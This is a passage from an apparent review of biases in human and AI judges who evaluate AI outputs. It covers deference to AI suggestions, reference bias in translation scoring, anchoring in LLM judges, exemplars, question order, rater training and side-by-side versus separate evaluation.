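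Deliberately wrong suggestions would better test whether annotators learn from suggestions or defer to them, provided that a control group judges the same items without help. Correct suggestions should improve answers either way, but wrong ones should do little damage if annotators are learning and more if they are deferring.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test, run at Google DeepMind. Online workers checked whether sentences from a Google chatbot's answers were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already established the correct verdicts, and an AI assistant had researched the same sentences. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of the assistant's work.

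People both learned from the assistant and deferred to it. When the assistant was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict answered correctly 86% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When it was wrong, seeing all three cut their odds of answering correctly by more than half. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly better than without help.

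People who saw only the search results and quotations did better. They were right 79% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and 64% when it was wrong, compared with 62% for unassisted people on the same sentences. This looks much more like learning. A verdict shown without reasoning or a confidence figure didn't significantly reduce accuracy either, so a verdict may do more harm when it comes with a persuasive argument.

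The effect of assistance also changed with practice. In a later round, when unassisted people had become more accurate, people did significantly worse with the full display, which included a confidence figure, than with no help. In an additional experiment, Jain and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy, but this didn't reduce people's reliance on wrong verdicts.

How easily people can check a suggestion seems to strongly affect whether they catch its errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's definitions. Those with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. People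 also rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they rejected.

Every participant saw suggestions, so the study can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without them. Some of the mistakes must be due to difficulty, because only 21% of people accepted one tricky suggestion that was correct. Still, if the wrong suggestions people accept are mostly ones that take interpretation to check, then human review is unreliable for subjective labels like those in the New York study.

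Berzak and colleagues used a different approach that could also work for tasks without an agreed answer. Wherever their three answer keys differed, an annotator who hadn't worked on the sentence ranked the options without knowing where each came from. These annotators were students with two months of training and several months of experience. They preferred the key written from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases, and in 74% to 85% of cases where a reviewer had approved something that only one parser had proposed. The reviewers had evidently let through mistakes that other trained people could see. When both parsers had proposed the same thing, the preference for the key written from scratch was much weaker (52% to 58%), so an approved suggestion was not always worse.

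### Reference answers and marked errors in translation

Judges of machine translation have worked with material like this for decades, often a professional's reference translation. Judges who compare a machine's version with a reference in the same language don't need to know the original language. This makes many more people eligible, as *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) points out. But a sentence can have several good translations, and the reference shows only one.

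*Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) tested whether the choice of reference translation affects human scores. Four groups of five people scored the same 100 machine translations from Chinese on a scale of 1 to 5, and each group saw a different professional translation as the reference. One machine translation was "But all this is beyond the control of you." It averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and 2.0 in the group whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself."

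Across all 100 sentences, the groups' averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. This range overstates the effect of the references, because each group contained different people, and some may have been stricter. Fomicheva and Specia also picked sentences for which the references differed most in their similarity to the machine's version. Their better evidence is that two people agreed slightly more when they had the same reference than when they had different ones. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.37 with the same reference and 0.33 with different ones.

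One solution is to show judges the original text, as *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) did to avoid reference bias, but this requires bilingual judges. References remain common in automatic scoring, where *REBEAL* (2026) treats them as a source of bias. A judge who compares a chatbot's answer with a reference answer could be biased in the same way and mark down a good answer for taking a different approach.

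More recently, researchers have tried showing translation judges possible errors. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators score translations out of 100, with or without error marks from a GPT-4-based system. The translators could edit the marks and chose the scores themselves. With the marks, they recorded about 1.6 errors per passage instead of 0.5, and the average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7. The correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533.

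As in the New York study, people's judgments moved closer to the AI's and to one another's. They may also have become more accurate, since scores given with the AI's marks agreed more closely with ratings other experts had made without them. To check for blind trust, Zouhar and colleagues inserted nonsense that the AI had left unmarked, such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Translators with AI marks scored the spoiled version lower than the original 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without. Yet they were more likely to mark the nonsense as an error (71% against 56%), so the results don't clearly show either deference or vigilance.

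The circular problem reappeared when the error-marking system and the translators it assisted both ranked a translation system built on GPT-4 first. That system may have been the best, but Zouhar and colleagues warn of a bias towards systems that use the same underlying model as the error-marking system. They also advise against using scores from assisted translators to evaluate automatic metrics.

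*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct evidence on expert judges. Professional translators reviewed lists of errors marked earlier by themselves, a colleague or an automatic system, without knowing which. For one document in each of two language pairs, the researchers added false error marks at random places and labelled them as major. Reviewers left 12.8% of these unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones, although the researchers had expected almost none. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%. The median reviewer kept 8.8% and 13.5%, respectively.

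Most experts removed most of the errors that were plainly false. Riley and colleagues also found that reviewing improved the work overall. Because agreement between people who had seen the same list could be misleading, they compared separate groups whose lists came from different people. These groups agreed more after reviewing than before. Lists from the automatic systems also helped: people who started from them came closer to the reviewed, human-only annotations than people who started without a list.

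Much of the benefit came from finding errors that the first pass had missed. Even translators reviewing their own lists found 30% to 41% more errors. This supports the defence of pre-annotation, because it shows that careful experts miss many errors. It also suggests that some of the benefit comes from a second look, which needs no AI.

### Automated judges shown earlier scores

Automated judges also often receive earlier verdicts, such as when a system rewrites an answer until a judge accepts it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was random but always below the pass mark of 4.

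Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with this information. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for one Llama model to 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. In one detailed test of GPT-4.1, an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9, unlike in most anchoring experiments with people. The model may have taken any score below 4 as a sign that the text had already failed, but the value did matter in a test on another text. Because the prompt also included an attempt number, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the score itself. All eight models are older than today's leading ones.

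Earlier labels had a similar effect on a company's real data. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 marketing messages that another model had misclassified. It corrected 22% of them when it didn't see the earlier label and 11% when it did. In a separate set, it changed 17 of 167 correct answers to a wrong label the researchers had supplied. Telling it to ignore the earlier information prevented the loss of accuracy on that set but didn't help with the numerical scores.

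Unlike random scores, real earlier scores might improve a judgment. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that they can help raters calibrate, meaning use the scale more consistently, when individual ratings are noisy. Suppose two judges' scores on a 100-point scale are each typically off by 20 points, and their errors are unrelated. If the second judge sees the first score and averages it with their own, the result will typically be off by about 14 points.

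That is an improvement if the company uses only the second score. If it averages the two scores, as many do, the first judge's opinion makes up three quarters of the result and the typical error is about 16. If the second judge had not seen the first score, the average would have had a typical error of 14.

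## Examples, wording and question order in the instructions

The examples, wording and question order in the instructions can shift judges' verdicts, even if the judges never see each other's verdicts. Because every judge reads the same instructions, the shift affects all of them at once.

### What an exemplar teaches

Guidelines for judges rely on words like "severe", "helpful" and "misleading", and people set different thresholds for them. An example, such as a response labeled "severe", shows where the company sets its threshold. But any example has many features, and the judge has to guess which ones led to the label.

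Suppose a guideline defines severe harm as content that could help someone do serious damage, and illustrates it with instructions for a pipe bomb, a recipe for a nerve agent, and a guide to making a rifle fire automatically. A judge then has to grade a phone script for posing as a bank's security team, with advice on choosing elderly victims and moving their money before they notice. The script is severe under the definition because people could lose their life savings, but it involves no weapon or physical injury. The three examples fit two readings equally well, so one judge may infer that severe harm means bodily harm and rate the script as less severe, while another may infer that it means usable steps towards serious damage and rate the script as severe.

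Adding a fraud case labelled severe would show judges that the topic alone doesn't determine the grade. So would adding a weapons case labelled mild, such as a general account of why gunpowder burns. Adding more weapons cases labelled severe wouldn't help.

### Patterns that writers copy from examples

Some of the clearest evidence that people pick up incidental features of examples comes from a related task, writing test questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 collections of questions used to test language models. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading instructions with a few examples. For each collection, Parmar and colleagues found the most common word pattern in the examples and searched for it in the workers' questions.

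On average, 72.7% of the examples in a set of instructions shared one pattern, and 60.5% of the workers' questions had it too. The instructions for one collection, about how long events last, gave three examples that all began with "how long", and 87.6% of the resulting test questions began the same way. In five collections, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples.

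"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so these rates don't prove copying. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the students had seen examples and in 38% when they hadn't. For the other task, the share of questions asking for someone's name was 32% with examples and 8% without. Only ten people took part, but the differences are large.

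The copying also affected the scores of models trained and tested on these questions. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the smaller models in the study, across seven collections.

| Questions used in training | Score on test questions with the pattern | Score on other test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with the pattern | 55.9 | 42.2 |
| All | 56.4 | 52.4 |

A test made up mostly of patterned questions would overstate what these models could do. Part of the gap between the two scores could be because the unpatterned questions were harder. Difficulty can't explain all of it, though, because training on all the questions raised the score on unpatterned questions by 10 points and left the score on patterned ones almost unchanged. About two thirds of that rise came from a single collection. Larger models had smaller gaps, and today's models are far larger than any in the study.

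These workers wrote items and did not grade outputs. People who write red-team prompts after reading sample attacks are in a similar position, and may well produce variations on the samples. Judges who only pick a grade have no phrasing to copy, so examples can only affect them by changing how they read a response. Research on examination marking is more directly relevant to that effect.

### Benchmark essays

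Examiners have long used sample essays to show what a given mark looks like. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023), in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, compared this with two other methods by randomly assigning 36 undergraduates, who received no training, to mark letters by primary school pupils in one of three ways. One group gave each letter a mark from 1 to 10 for overall impression, with a list of criteria in mind. Another used a checklist of 15 features. The third compared each letter with five benchmark letters scored 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130, each with an explanation of its score.

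Differences between markers accounted for 35% of the variation in the impression marks and 8% with the benchmarks. Differences between pupils, which a school wants to measure, accounted for 23% of the variation in the impression marks and 33% with the benchmarks. With the checklist, differences between markers also accounted for 8%, but a pupil's result depended more on which of two letters the marker had read.

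The benchmarks did not clearly help markers agree about which letters were better. For one writing task, the reliability of a single marker's ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.64 with benchmarks and 0.48 without. For the other task, it was 0.48 with benchmarks and 0.60 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most likely, sample letters bring harsh and lenient markers to a common level of severity without much changing which letters they prefer.

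A second experiment tested a problem similar to that of the weapons exemplars. Ten new markers used benchmark letters in which pupils complained to a company about a promotion. When they marked complaints about a different promotion, they agreed as well as before. When they marked letters giving advice to another child, the reliability of the combined marks fell from about 0.91 to 0.87 in one group and from 0.92 to 0.84 in the other, though only the second drop was statistically significant. The markers also found the advice letters much harder to rate. They always marked these letters last, so tiredness may have contributed, but the results suggest that exemplars carry over to a new topic more easily than to a new kind of text. By analogy, an exemplar about a pipe bomb might help people judge outputs about nerve agents but help much less with outputs about fraud.

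A company could at least notice that the markers disagreed. If judges had all drawn the same wrong lesson from the weapons cases, there would be no disagreement to alert the company to the mistake.

Different examples can also lead to different verdicts under the same rubric. *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009) tested this with anchor papers, which are sample essays that represent the points on a scoring scale. Examiners scored the same pieces of writing with the same rubric, but one set of anchor papers came from a single school grade and the other from three. The scores and the ranking of the pieces differed between the two sets. Adding a constant to one set of scores could correct for a difference in strictness, but not for a difference in ranking.

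Benchmarks may also discourage raters from giving extreme marks. Bouwer et al., in *Comparative Approaches to the Assessment of Writing*, found that benchmark ratings were highly consistent but tended to cluster around the middle of the scale. That would be a problem in safety work, where the worst cases matter most.

Evidence from text annotation also favours examples, but is less clear-cut. In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) had annotators classify dismissive remarks in scientific peer reviews, such as calling a result unsurprising. They improved their guidelines over three rounds, then had new annotators, all PhD students with reviewing experience, try each version. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.32 with the original guidelines, 0.36 with fuller descriptions and 0.48 once every category had examples. However, the last version was tested on a new set of 50 remarks,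 which may have been easier to classify, and the annotators had had more practice by then.

### The wording and order of questions

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" something than when asked whether it should "allow" it. Such wording changes affect answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones, and many of the questions that judges of AI outputs answer are about opinions.

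In a small test in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), fifteen people rated the harmfulness of two prompts for AI systems from 1 to 100, along with a reworded version of each that had the same meaning. The average rating moved by 17.7 points across the two pairs. Only one of the shifts was statistically significant, and the figure is very rough because there were so few people and prompts. The test reworded the prompts being rated, not the question to the judges, so it mainly suggests that judges' harm ratings respond to phrasing as well as content.

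The evidence on question order is better. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment, led by Jacob Beck, in which annotators said whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The share labelled offensive hardly depended on the order (35.4% and 33.8%).

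One possible explanation is that an annotator who dislikes a tweet wants to record that dislike somewhere. If the first question is about hate speech, answering "yes" is the only way to record it. An annotator who has already called the tweet offensive can be stricter about what counts as hate speech. A company that asks its judges "Is this response harmful?" before "Is it rude?" might see the same effect.

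Kern and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 917 annotators and 3,000 tweets. They randomly assigned the annotators to five versions of the task and collected three annotations of every tweet in each version.

| Version of the task | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
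| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The order of the two screens now made a difference of only 1.4 points for hate speech, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment, so the larger figure is a poor guide to what a company should expect. Layout mattered more than order, with the single screen producing the fewest labels of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect that this is the most common design because it takes the fewest clicks. In the versions with two long batches, annotators used each label less often when it came second, perhaps because they were tired.

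The team then trained BERT, a small language model, separately on the labels from each version. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on tweets that have the label and accuracy on tweets that don't, so guessing scores 0.5. Models trained on the version with hate speech on the first screen scored 0.704 at detecting it, compared with 0.681 for models trained on the version with it on the second. For offensive language, models trained on the single-screen version scored lowest, at 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the rest.

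The models' individual predictions differed more than one would expect from these scores. For offensive language, models trained on the four versions with separate questions agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They agreed less with models trained on the single-screen version (0.68 to 0.75). Every version had different annotators, including the four that agreed closely, so the gap probably comes from the layout rather than the annotators.

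This should not be overstated, because the models did not do best on test labels from the version they were trained on. They should have if each version's labels had reflected a distinct idea of hate speech. The questionnaire may have changed how readily and how carelessly annotators said yes more than it changed what they meant by the words.

### The item that came before

Judges work through queues, and the score a judge has just given could act as an anchor for the next one. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for this with a simple equation:

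score = a + b × previous score + c × quality.

Here, quality is the experts' score or, for translations, the average score of many workers. If workers judge each item only on its merits, b is zero. A positive b means scores move towards the previous item's score, and a negative b means they move away from it.

When workers scored machine translations on a 100-point slider, each score influenced the next. The coefficient for this effect, b, was 0.030 among workers who passed strict quality checks and 0.192 among those whose work the checks rejected. For a reliable worker whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a previous score 20 points higher would raise the next one by about 0.6 points. This tiny effect shrank further over a batch of 100 sentences as workers settled into the task.

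The effect went the other way when workers judged which of two events happened first. Among those who were right at least 60% of the time, giving one answer cut the odds of giving it again on the next pair by about 43%. This would lower a 50% chance of giving that answer to about 36%. People may expect answers to alternate, as some gamblers expect red after a run of black.

Contrast can affect ratings on a scale too. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator noticed that a text seemed more objective when it followed a series of highly subjective ones. This is one person's impression, but a judge who has just read several very bad chatbot responses might similarly rate a less bad one too highly.

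Adding judges doesn't remove the effect if they all see the same order. In the translation data, sentences scored by a single worker were rated 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. When the scores of 15 workers were averaged, the difference was still 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the shifts differ between workers and mostly cancel out.

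Shuffling removes useful context when earlier items contain relevant information. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), crowdworkers rated the emotion in spoken remarks, either in their original sequence or in random order. The ratings differed, and workers agreed more closely when the order was random. But a remark that sounds cheerful alone can sound bitter after the one before it, so the ratings made in sequence could be more accurate despite the lower agreement. Judges may likewise agree more about a chatbot's reply, but rate it less accurately, when they see it outside its conversation.

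### Training judges towards a standard

Some organisations also teach judges how to apply written exemplars. In frame-of-reference training, which employers use to prepare people who rate staff, a trainer explains what good and bad performance look like on each criterion. The trainees then rate a practice case, and the trainer tells them what score it should have received and why. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined over four times as many studies as an earlier review and concluded that the method improves accuracy.

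Accuracy in this research usually means closeness to scores experts have agreed on, and the training teaches the experts' standard. Higher accuracy after training therefore shows that people can learn that standard, which is useful if the experts are right.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) went further by trying to make people's preferences fit the formula that a training algorithm assumes. Participants learned the rules of a simple delivery game, then compared pairs of short clips of a vehicle driving around a map. In a simplified version of the game, players lose 1 point for each move, gain 1 for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal.

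A common assumption is that people prefer the clip with more points. Another is that they prefer the clip with less regret, which is the number of points the driver's moves gave up compared with the best possible play. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45. In clip A it drives three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, scoring −2. In clip B it drives three moves towards the goal, scoring −3.

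Clip A has more points. But after clip A the vehicle is eight moves from the goal, and the best total it can still reach is −2 + 50 − 8 = 40, so its regret is 5. The regret of clip B is 0. Each formula feeds the difference into the sigmoid function σ from the Bradley–Terry model:

Points: P(A beats B) = σ(−2 − (−3)) = σ(1) ≈ 0.73

Regret: P(A beats B) = σ(0 − 5) = σ(−5) ≈ 0.007

An algorithm that assumes the wrong formula will learn the wrong thing from a preference for B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of getting people's preferences to match one formula or the other. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant shift compared with a control group.

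| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift towards points | Shift towards low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's points or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught this in one game, then collected preferences in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, but small | No |

The control group in the last experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Rewording a question is easy, but the effects can be hard to predict. In a follow-up game with an element of chance, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move people towards a third formula. The shift towards that formula wasn't significant, but people moved significantly towards low regret.

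The researchers also used the preferences to train a virtual driver. In most cases, preferences from people they had influenced led to good driving more often than the control group's did. The exception was the group that had learned to add up points. Their answers fitted the points formula better than the control group's did, but an algorithm that assumed that formula learned less from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical difficulty in working out the game's rewards from such comparisons.

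Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what those people valued. That is plausible in a game where everyone has learned the same points system and the researchers can check the driving against it, so training is a form of calibration. Chatbot answers have no such points system. If a company teaches judges that concise answers are better and then reports that people prefer its concise new model, its own teaching has produced that finding.

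Whether that matters depends on which of Coyne's three roles the judge has. Judges who stand in for the designers should learn the designers' standard, so a company that wants fraud graded as severely as weapons should tell them. Judges who supply evidence can be taught to apply a definition or check a source, but teaching them what the public finds offensive would replace the evidence the company hired them to provide. In the third role, a representative group makes the decision, and training its members towards a verdict takes that decision away from them.

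Many real programmes calibrate judges on some questions and decide others for them, and a single training session may do both. A company that collects ratings before training can at least see which ones the training changed. Newman, Brodsky and colleagues (2016) did this in *Frame-of-Reference Training*, where they asked Harvard Medical School staff to rate a recorded lecture before the training started. To find out whether the new ratings are better, the company also needs cases with answers that don't come from the trainers.

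## Judging answers side by side or one at a time

After settling its instructions, a company must decide whether judges will see one answer at a time, which is called separate evaluation, or two or more side by side, which is called joint evaluation. Lichtenstein and Slovic produced their preference reversals by asking two different questions about the same bets. Switching from separate to joint evaluation can reverse preferences even when the question stays the same.

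### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one of them would pay $24 on average for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. Students who saw both would pay $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger. The $4 difference among students who saw only one dictionary could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal in preference between the two conditions was highly significant.

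Hsee explained this by evaluability, which is how easily people can judge an attribute without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they all know that a torn cover is a defect. They therefore price a dictionary largely by its cover when they see it alone, but when they see both, they notice that one has only half as many entries as the other.

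How easy an attribute is to judge depends on what the judge already knows. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), 294 students rated a fictional university applicant's potential from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score from an invented test. The table shows the average ratings.

| What the students knew about the test | Score of 1,100 | Score of 1,200 | Score of 1,300 | Score of 1,400 |
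|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

When students had no further information, the best possible score earned an applicant hardly more than the worst. Students who knew the average could sort scores into good and bad, but only those who knew the range told all four scores apart. A judge who reads an answer listing four side effects of a medicine, but doesn't know whether a good answer would list four or fourteen, is in the same position as the students who had no further information.

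The same kind of information can make a reversal disappear. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion is better. Those who saw only one player priced the 5-disc player at $212 and the 20-disc player at $256, while those who saw both priced them at $228 and $204. Other students also learned that distortion usually ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. They priced the 5-disc player higher in both modes, at $222 versus $177 when they saw one player and $222 versus $186 when they saw both.

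By analogy, a company might get some of the benefit of comparison without showing a rival answer, by telling judges what range to expect.

### A reversal with two AI answers

A simple formula shows how a reversal comes about. Give each answer a mark from 0 to 10 for an attribute that is hard to judge alone (h) and another for one that is easy to judge alone (e). The judge's overall score is

score = w × h + (1 − w) × e,

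where the weight w is low in separate evaluation and higher in joint evaluation.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a tenant's duties under a long rental contract. Answer A lists nearly all of them but reads clumsily, so it deserves 9 for completeness and 4 for style. Answer B reads smoothly but misses about half, so it deserves 5 for completeness and 8 for style. A judge who hasn't read the contract can't tell from B alone that anything is missing, and so gives completeness a weight of only 0.2. When the judge sees both answers, the gaps in B become obvious and the weight rises to 0.6.

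| Mode | Score of answer A | Score of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate (w = 0.2) | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.4 |
| Joint (w = 0.6) | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate how the same judge could honestly prefer B in one mode and A in the other. A reward model would then learn opposite preferences from the two sets of labels.

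The preference reverses only if the answers differ enough on the hard attribute. A beats B when w × (9 − 5) is greater than (1 − w) × (8 − 4), or when w is above 0.5. If A deserved only 6 for completeness, A would win only if w were above 0.8, and the judge in this example would prefer B in both modes.

Comparing answers also helps only where they differ. If both leave out the duty to insure the flat, the judge will probably miss the omission whether they see the answers together or separately. If the answers give different notice periods, the judge learns that at least one is wrong, but still has to find out which.

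### When less looks better

The dictionaries involve a trade-off, since someone might reasonably care about a torn cover. In *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998), by contrast, one option was better in every way that should matter. One experiment asked 104 students what they would pay for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so 31 of its pieces were intact. In a second experiment, 69 students priced servings of ice cream in cups of different sizes.

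| Option | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen with the other |
|---|---|---|
| 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| 31 intact pieces and 9 broken ones | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, overfilling a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |

People who see only one set of dinnerware judge it by the share of its pieces that are intact, so a set with nine broken pieces looks bad. People who see both sets can compare how many intact pieces each one has. Those who see only one set aren't knowingly preferring the worse option, because they don't know about the other set.

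In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023), Vonasch, Hung and colleagues repeated these experiments with 403 people. In separate evaluation, people again valued the smaller dinnerware set more (d = 0.76, compared with 0.97 originally). The ice cream effect was smaller than before (0.32, compared with 0.74). In joint evaluation, people again valued the larger serving of ice cream more, but the preference for the larger dinnerware set almost vanished (0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero). So people who judge one option at a time seem to undervalue good things that come with flawed ones, but comparing options side by side may not fully correct this.

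A chatbot's answer can resemble the larger dinnerware set. Suppose a user asks for restaurants, and one answer lists 24 good ones while another lists the same 24, seven more good ones and nine that have closed. A judge who sees only the longer list may score it poorly, even though it has more good restaurants. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much harm the nine bad entries could do. Broken saucers can be thrown away, but a closed restaurant might waste an evening, and nine wrong doses in a list of 40 could kill someone. The low score would be right for the list of doses, and a joint evaluation that rewarded it for its extra correct entries would be less reliable.

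### Adding and averaging

Answers can also contain parts that are only mildly useful. Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, found that such parts tend to lower a separate evaluation and raise a joint one. In one of their four studies, law professors assessed candidates for a teaching post. Adding publications in middling journals to a CV that already listed one in a better journal made the candidate look worse when the professors judged the CV alone, and better when they judged it next to another.

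Weaver and Garcia's explanation is that people roughly average the items in separate evaluation and add them up in joint evaluation. If the good publication is worth 9 and two middling ones are worth 5 each, including the middling ones lowers the average from 9 to about 6.3 but raises the total from 9 to 19. In another study, each additional mildly good item lowered the separate evaluation and raised the joint one by a similar amount.

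The studies concerned things like CVs and product bundles, so the likely effect on judgments of AI outputs is an inference. Suppose a user asks why a laptop won't charge, and a chatbot correctly suggests cleaning the charging port. A second version also suggests restarting the laptop, trying another socket and checking for updates. Judges who see one version at a time might prefer the short one, because the extra tips dilute a good answer. Judges who compare the two might prefer the long one, because it contains everything in the short one and more. If so, a model trained on pairwise labels would learn to pad its answers with modest tips more than one trained on individual scores.

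Padding that only repeats the main point is different because it adds nothing to the total. A company could test the inference cheaply by taking answers its judges like, adding a few mediocre tips to half of them, and having the answers judged both side by side and one at a time.

### Harms of different kinds

People who judge one case at a time also have trouble comparing different kinds of harm. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001), 1,035 Texans eligible for jury service each read a short legal case. The company in the case had caused either a physical injury, for instance to a child hospitalized after a childproof cap failed, or a financial loss, for instance by selling repainted cars as new. Participants either rated how severely the company deserved punishment, from 0 to 8, or set punitive damages, which a company pays as punishment on top of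 compensation. They then read a case of the other kind, said whether it deserved more or less punishment than the first, and judged it in the same way.

All the companies had annual profits of about $150 million and already owed $500,000 in compensation. The median award for an injury was $1 million when people judged the case alone and $2.25 million when they had just compared it with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 8 shifted in the same way, so the difficulty of putting a price on wrongdoing can't be the whole explanation. Charitable causes that protected people's health similarly gained when participants compared them with environmental causes.

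Sunstein and colleagues think people judge a case against others of its own kind. We call an eagle large and a cabin small because we compare them with other birds and other buildings. In the same way, a serious fraud can seem as outrageous as a serious injury until someone has to compare the two.

The wording plausibly exaggerated the contrast, because participants had to say which case deserved more punishment just before they set the second award. It is less plausible that participants grew harsher with practice. The comparison always came second, but awards for the financial cases in the comparisons, which also came second, stayed about the same.

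Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues questioned how much this matters in real courts. They argued that people would not tolerate large numbers of incoherent verdicts, yet the legal system seems to work well. They also cited research in which the amount of compensation explained 46% to 47% of the variation in punitive damages. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues replied in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002) that awards can be predictable and still be incoherent. Compensation tends to be higher for commercial fraud than for injuries. If juries base punitive damages on compensation, they will predictably punish fraud more heavily, even if the same jurors would judge the injury to be worse when they saw both cases together. They add that few people would notice the incoherence, because nobody has to look at the whole pattern of awards.

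Eisenberg and colleagues analysed data that gave the theory some support. They reasoned that court judges, who see many kinds of case, should punish injuries more heavily, relative to the compensation awarded, than juries do, and found that they did. Sunstein and colleagues welcomed the result, but said they knew of no direct evidence that court judges spontaneously compare cases of different kinds.

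Two other critics doubted that inconsistency between categories is always a fault. Cary Coglianese observed that penalties can differ for good reasons. For example, the fine for injuring birds might be higher than the fine for endangering workers because employers also face penalties under state law. Mark Kelman argued that people sometimes judge better when they stay within a category. Sunstein and colleagues largely agreed, and said they had never claimed that comparing across categories is always best.

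Red-team grading has a similar structure when a company assigns each judge one type of harm. A judge who grades only insults may give the nastiest one a 5 out of 5, while a judge who grades only weapons advice may give a vague recipe for explosives a 3. Each grade makes sense within its category, but both judges might reverse the order if they saw the two responses together. Nobody seems to have tested this on red-team findings. Coglianese's point also applies here, because the recipe might deserve the lower grade if other safeguards make it hard to use.

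### Caution and accuracy in police lineups

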